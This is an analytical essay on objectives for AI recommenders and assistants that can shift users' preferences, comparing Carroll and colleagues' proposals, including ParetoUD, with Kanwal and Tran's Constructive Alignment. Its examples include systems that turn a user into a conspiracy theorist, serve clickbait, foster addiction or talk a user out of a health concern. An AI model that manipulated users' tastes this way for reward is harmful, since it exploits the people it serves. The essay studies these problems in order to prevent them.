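The initial objective ignores changes in taste, which is meant to remove the system's reason to cause them. This protects Bob if he still holds his original views when the designer measures his tastes. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the service keeps showing him conspiracy content, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

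Updating the estimate more often reduces lock-in but may not remove it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant whose picture *M* of a user's values *V* follows them with a delay. Contact with the assistant pulls the user back towards that picture, while experience pulls the user towards *E*, the values that best suit present conditions. Without the model's social influence and random exploration, the equations are

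$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

If *E* moves at a steady pace, the user's values eventually trail it by 1 + *α*/*λ* times as much as they would without the assistant. With *α* = 0.1, the gap is three times as large at a slow update rate of *λ* = 0.05, but only 1.2 times as large at *λ* = 0.5. The extra lag follows from an assumption, untested in the model, that assistants pull people towards their past values.

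### The reluctant poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it, and under his new preferences every step scores −10.

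An assistant that serves Derek's initial tastes makes him a poet and keeps him one, because the ambitious Derek would have wanted that. It causes him to lose his ambition, then keeps him unhappy for the sake of that ambition. The −10 could be any negative number, so the result could be arbitrarily bad for the Derek who lives with it. Someone who values achievement above happiness might still defend the assistant.

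The final objective gives an odder result. The assistant encourages Derek until just before the end and then stops, and his old ambition returns in time for him to look back with approval on his years as a poet.

The natural-shift objective was meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step according to the tastes the person would have had by then without the system. Carroll used a version of it in the 2022 simulation study, with random menus standing in for the absence of a recommender. Under this objective, the assistant still makes Derek a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without its influence. The objective also gives no credit for helping people develop better tastes than they would have alone.

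The constrained objective forbids any policy that changes how Derek's tastes develop. This rules out all influence on them, including a teacher's, and in many situations the only permitted policy may be to do nothing.

A privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right tastes, such as those the person would have if fully informed and calm. But someone has to decide which tastes are right. Serving the chosen tastes can also lead the person away from them, as happens if the designer picks the tastes of the ambitious Derek.

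### How far ahead the system plans

If systems influence people to earn more reward later, a system with a myopic objective, which ignores future reward, should have no reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues found that the planning horizon affects influence in three ways, not all in the same direction.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes 20 steps, a system trained with a 10-step horizon can't learn to do it.

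A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, as it does after the second step with Bob. Carroll and colleagues proved this more generally for deterministic settings where a person has two possible sets of tastes and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward per step after the change eventually exceeds the best average the system could get without it, the real-time objective always favours the change when the horizon is long enough.

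But a system with a longer horizon can account for harms that it would miss with a shorter one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who trusts a news feed scores a news story at 2 and clickbait at 3. After one piece of clickbait, the user permanently loses trust and scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. Over ten steps, showing clickbait first gives a total score of at most 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, while showing nine news stories and then clickbait gives 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. The ten-step plan still ends with clickbait because it ignores what happens afterwards. A system that makes a new two-step plan before every item would keep showing news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

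No planning horizon is safe in general. In one constructed example, the system benefits from influencing the user only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A service that lengthened its horizon to get rid of clickbait might end up making its users addicted.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a service always shows the video that it predicts will lead to the longest watch time over the rest of the session. It chooses only one video at a time, but each prediction includes the effect of everything that follows. Retraining on the results and repeating the process is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour stays stable, the service ends up with the same policy as one that planned ahead explicitly.

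### Changes that every version accepts

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits some influence without comparing different versions' scores. The UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy *π* has this property if every reachable version of the person expects at least as high a total from it as from inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{inaction}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

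The policy must also be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy that passes this test is better for one version and at least as good for all the others.

Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Inaction therefore fails the efficiency test, but both careers pass, so the objective doesn't determine which one to choose.

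For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes. The table compares what a system would do over several steps under each objective if it starts with the original Bob and the tired Diana.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News feed | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows conspiracies | Leaves him alone | Clickbait only at the end | Nudges her |
| Final | Shows conspiracies | Encourages him until just before the end | News | Nudges her |
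| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait while the user trusts it | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen tastes | Depends on the chosen tastes | Depends on the chosen tastes | Depends on the chosen tastes |
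| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

ParetoUD can be too cautious because it gives a veto to versions of a person that may never exist. Suppose the service could teach Bob to check his sources. Bob might welcome the lesson with his original preferences, but object to it if he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the service could also turn him into one, that possible objection would block the lesson, even though the lesson would make him less likely to become one.

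### What the designer would have to know

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the reward function of each version of a person and how people move between versions, but they also sketch a way to learn both. The designer would group people by state of mind, learn one reward function per group, and follow people over time to see how they move between groups. This requires observing people's states of mind, which none of the methods in earlier sections could do directly. It also assumes that people in the same state judge alike and change in the same way, which ignores any lasting differences between people that the state doesn't capture.

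Some objectives need less knowledge than this. A myopic system needs only today's choices or ratings, with the usual problems of interpreting them. A real-time system needs forecasts in principle, but reinforcement learning can find ways to change users that increase its reward by trial and error, without the designer modelling their tastes. So the real-time objective is among the easiest to put into practice, although it is also one of the most likely to encourage the system to influence users.

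The natural-shift, constrained and ParetoUD objectives all require an estimate of what would happen without the system. A service could get one by keeping some users off the system for a while and comparing them with the rest, but it isn't always clear what counts as inaction. A personal trainer can stay silent, while a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

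### When changing people is the purpose

Teaching and therapy are meant to change people. Kanwal and Tran note that schools try to develop fairness and self-control in children, and that health services try to change the preferences of people who smoke. AI systems can have similar effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to Bob, although it concerns beliefs rather than tastes.

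People may not want this kind of help from every system. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias.

Philosophers have proposed tests for acceptable influence. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person would also approve afterwards, and suggests requiring that people endorse the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every version of themselves the person could become. Diana's nudge passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's if the tired Diana is the one who judges it beforehand.

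Pettigrew has also proposed basing decisions on a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. This would allow some influence that one of those selves opposes. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward, but point out that nobody has a settled way to choose the weights and that reconsidering them at every step could produce inconsistent plans.

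They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic that AI systems can give acceptable help without a definition of optimal help. People help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of the best way to help someone who is changing, and societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no voting rule has every desirable property.

This seems reasonable, but it doesn't give a designer an objective to program. A good teacher can notice when a pupil starts to resent the help, and draws on details that the reward numbers omit, as most of us do when we distinguish Diana from Bob. A recommender would need a substitute for both abilities. Carroll and colleagues add that commercial pressure will often work against users' interests, even when the designer knows what acceptable help looks like.

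### Limits on influence instead of a perfect objective

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

| Criterion | What it requires | How a designer might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Compare the choices that each of these would recommend |
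| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't regret the course of events when looking back | Ask them at the end |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline policy | Randomly assign people to the system or the baseline, then offer everyone the same choices |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | Score people's stated beliefs against known facts |
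| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | Estimate how much control the person has over what happens next |

They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. It doesn't recommend inaction in Taylor's case, but the criticism applies to Bob's and Diana's cases.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest to measure. If a user gives a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen, their error on a standard measure called the Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.36 if they had said 60%. This works only where reliable answers exist. The friendlier chatbots in the month-long British study made people more inclined to think AI is conscious, but that belief can't be scored because there is no agreed answer.

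Bounded influence is measurable too, provided people's choices are an acceptable stand-in for their preferences. Kanwal and Tran's formula compares expected preferences under the system and the baseline:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Kanwal and Tran limit the sum of these gaps over time and the size of each one. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. If a system made half its users love jazz and the other half love folk, the average might not move. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the whole distribution of how tastes develop, so it would detect the split. Kanwal and Tran also intend the limit on each gap to control the speed of change, but as written, it allows a sudden jump to the limit as well as a slow drift. Limiting how much the gap can change from one step to the next would fix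 this.

The other three criteria are harder to apply. Surveys can measure reflective endorsement, but if Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, he would endorse what happened to him. Measuring inner coherence requires separating a person's wants from their values, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to do that. They also don't give a formula for empowerment, which requires a model of how the system affects both beliefs and preferences.

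Alice's case shows why the criteria have to be applied together. If an assistant talks her out of her concern for her health, her appetite no longer conflicts with her goals, and she approves of the result. The assistant therefore meets the coherence and endorsement criteria. Only a limit on influence, or a check on whether it misled her about the risks, would catch the problem.

How much a system may influence someone depends on the baseline against which its influence is measured. If the baseline is doing nothing, a chatbot that helps someone stop gambling has had a large and possibly forbidden influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit addiction, and suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as its baseline. A designer who used a human therapist as the baseline would first have to decide how much a good therapist should change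 a client.
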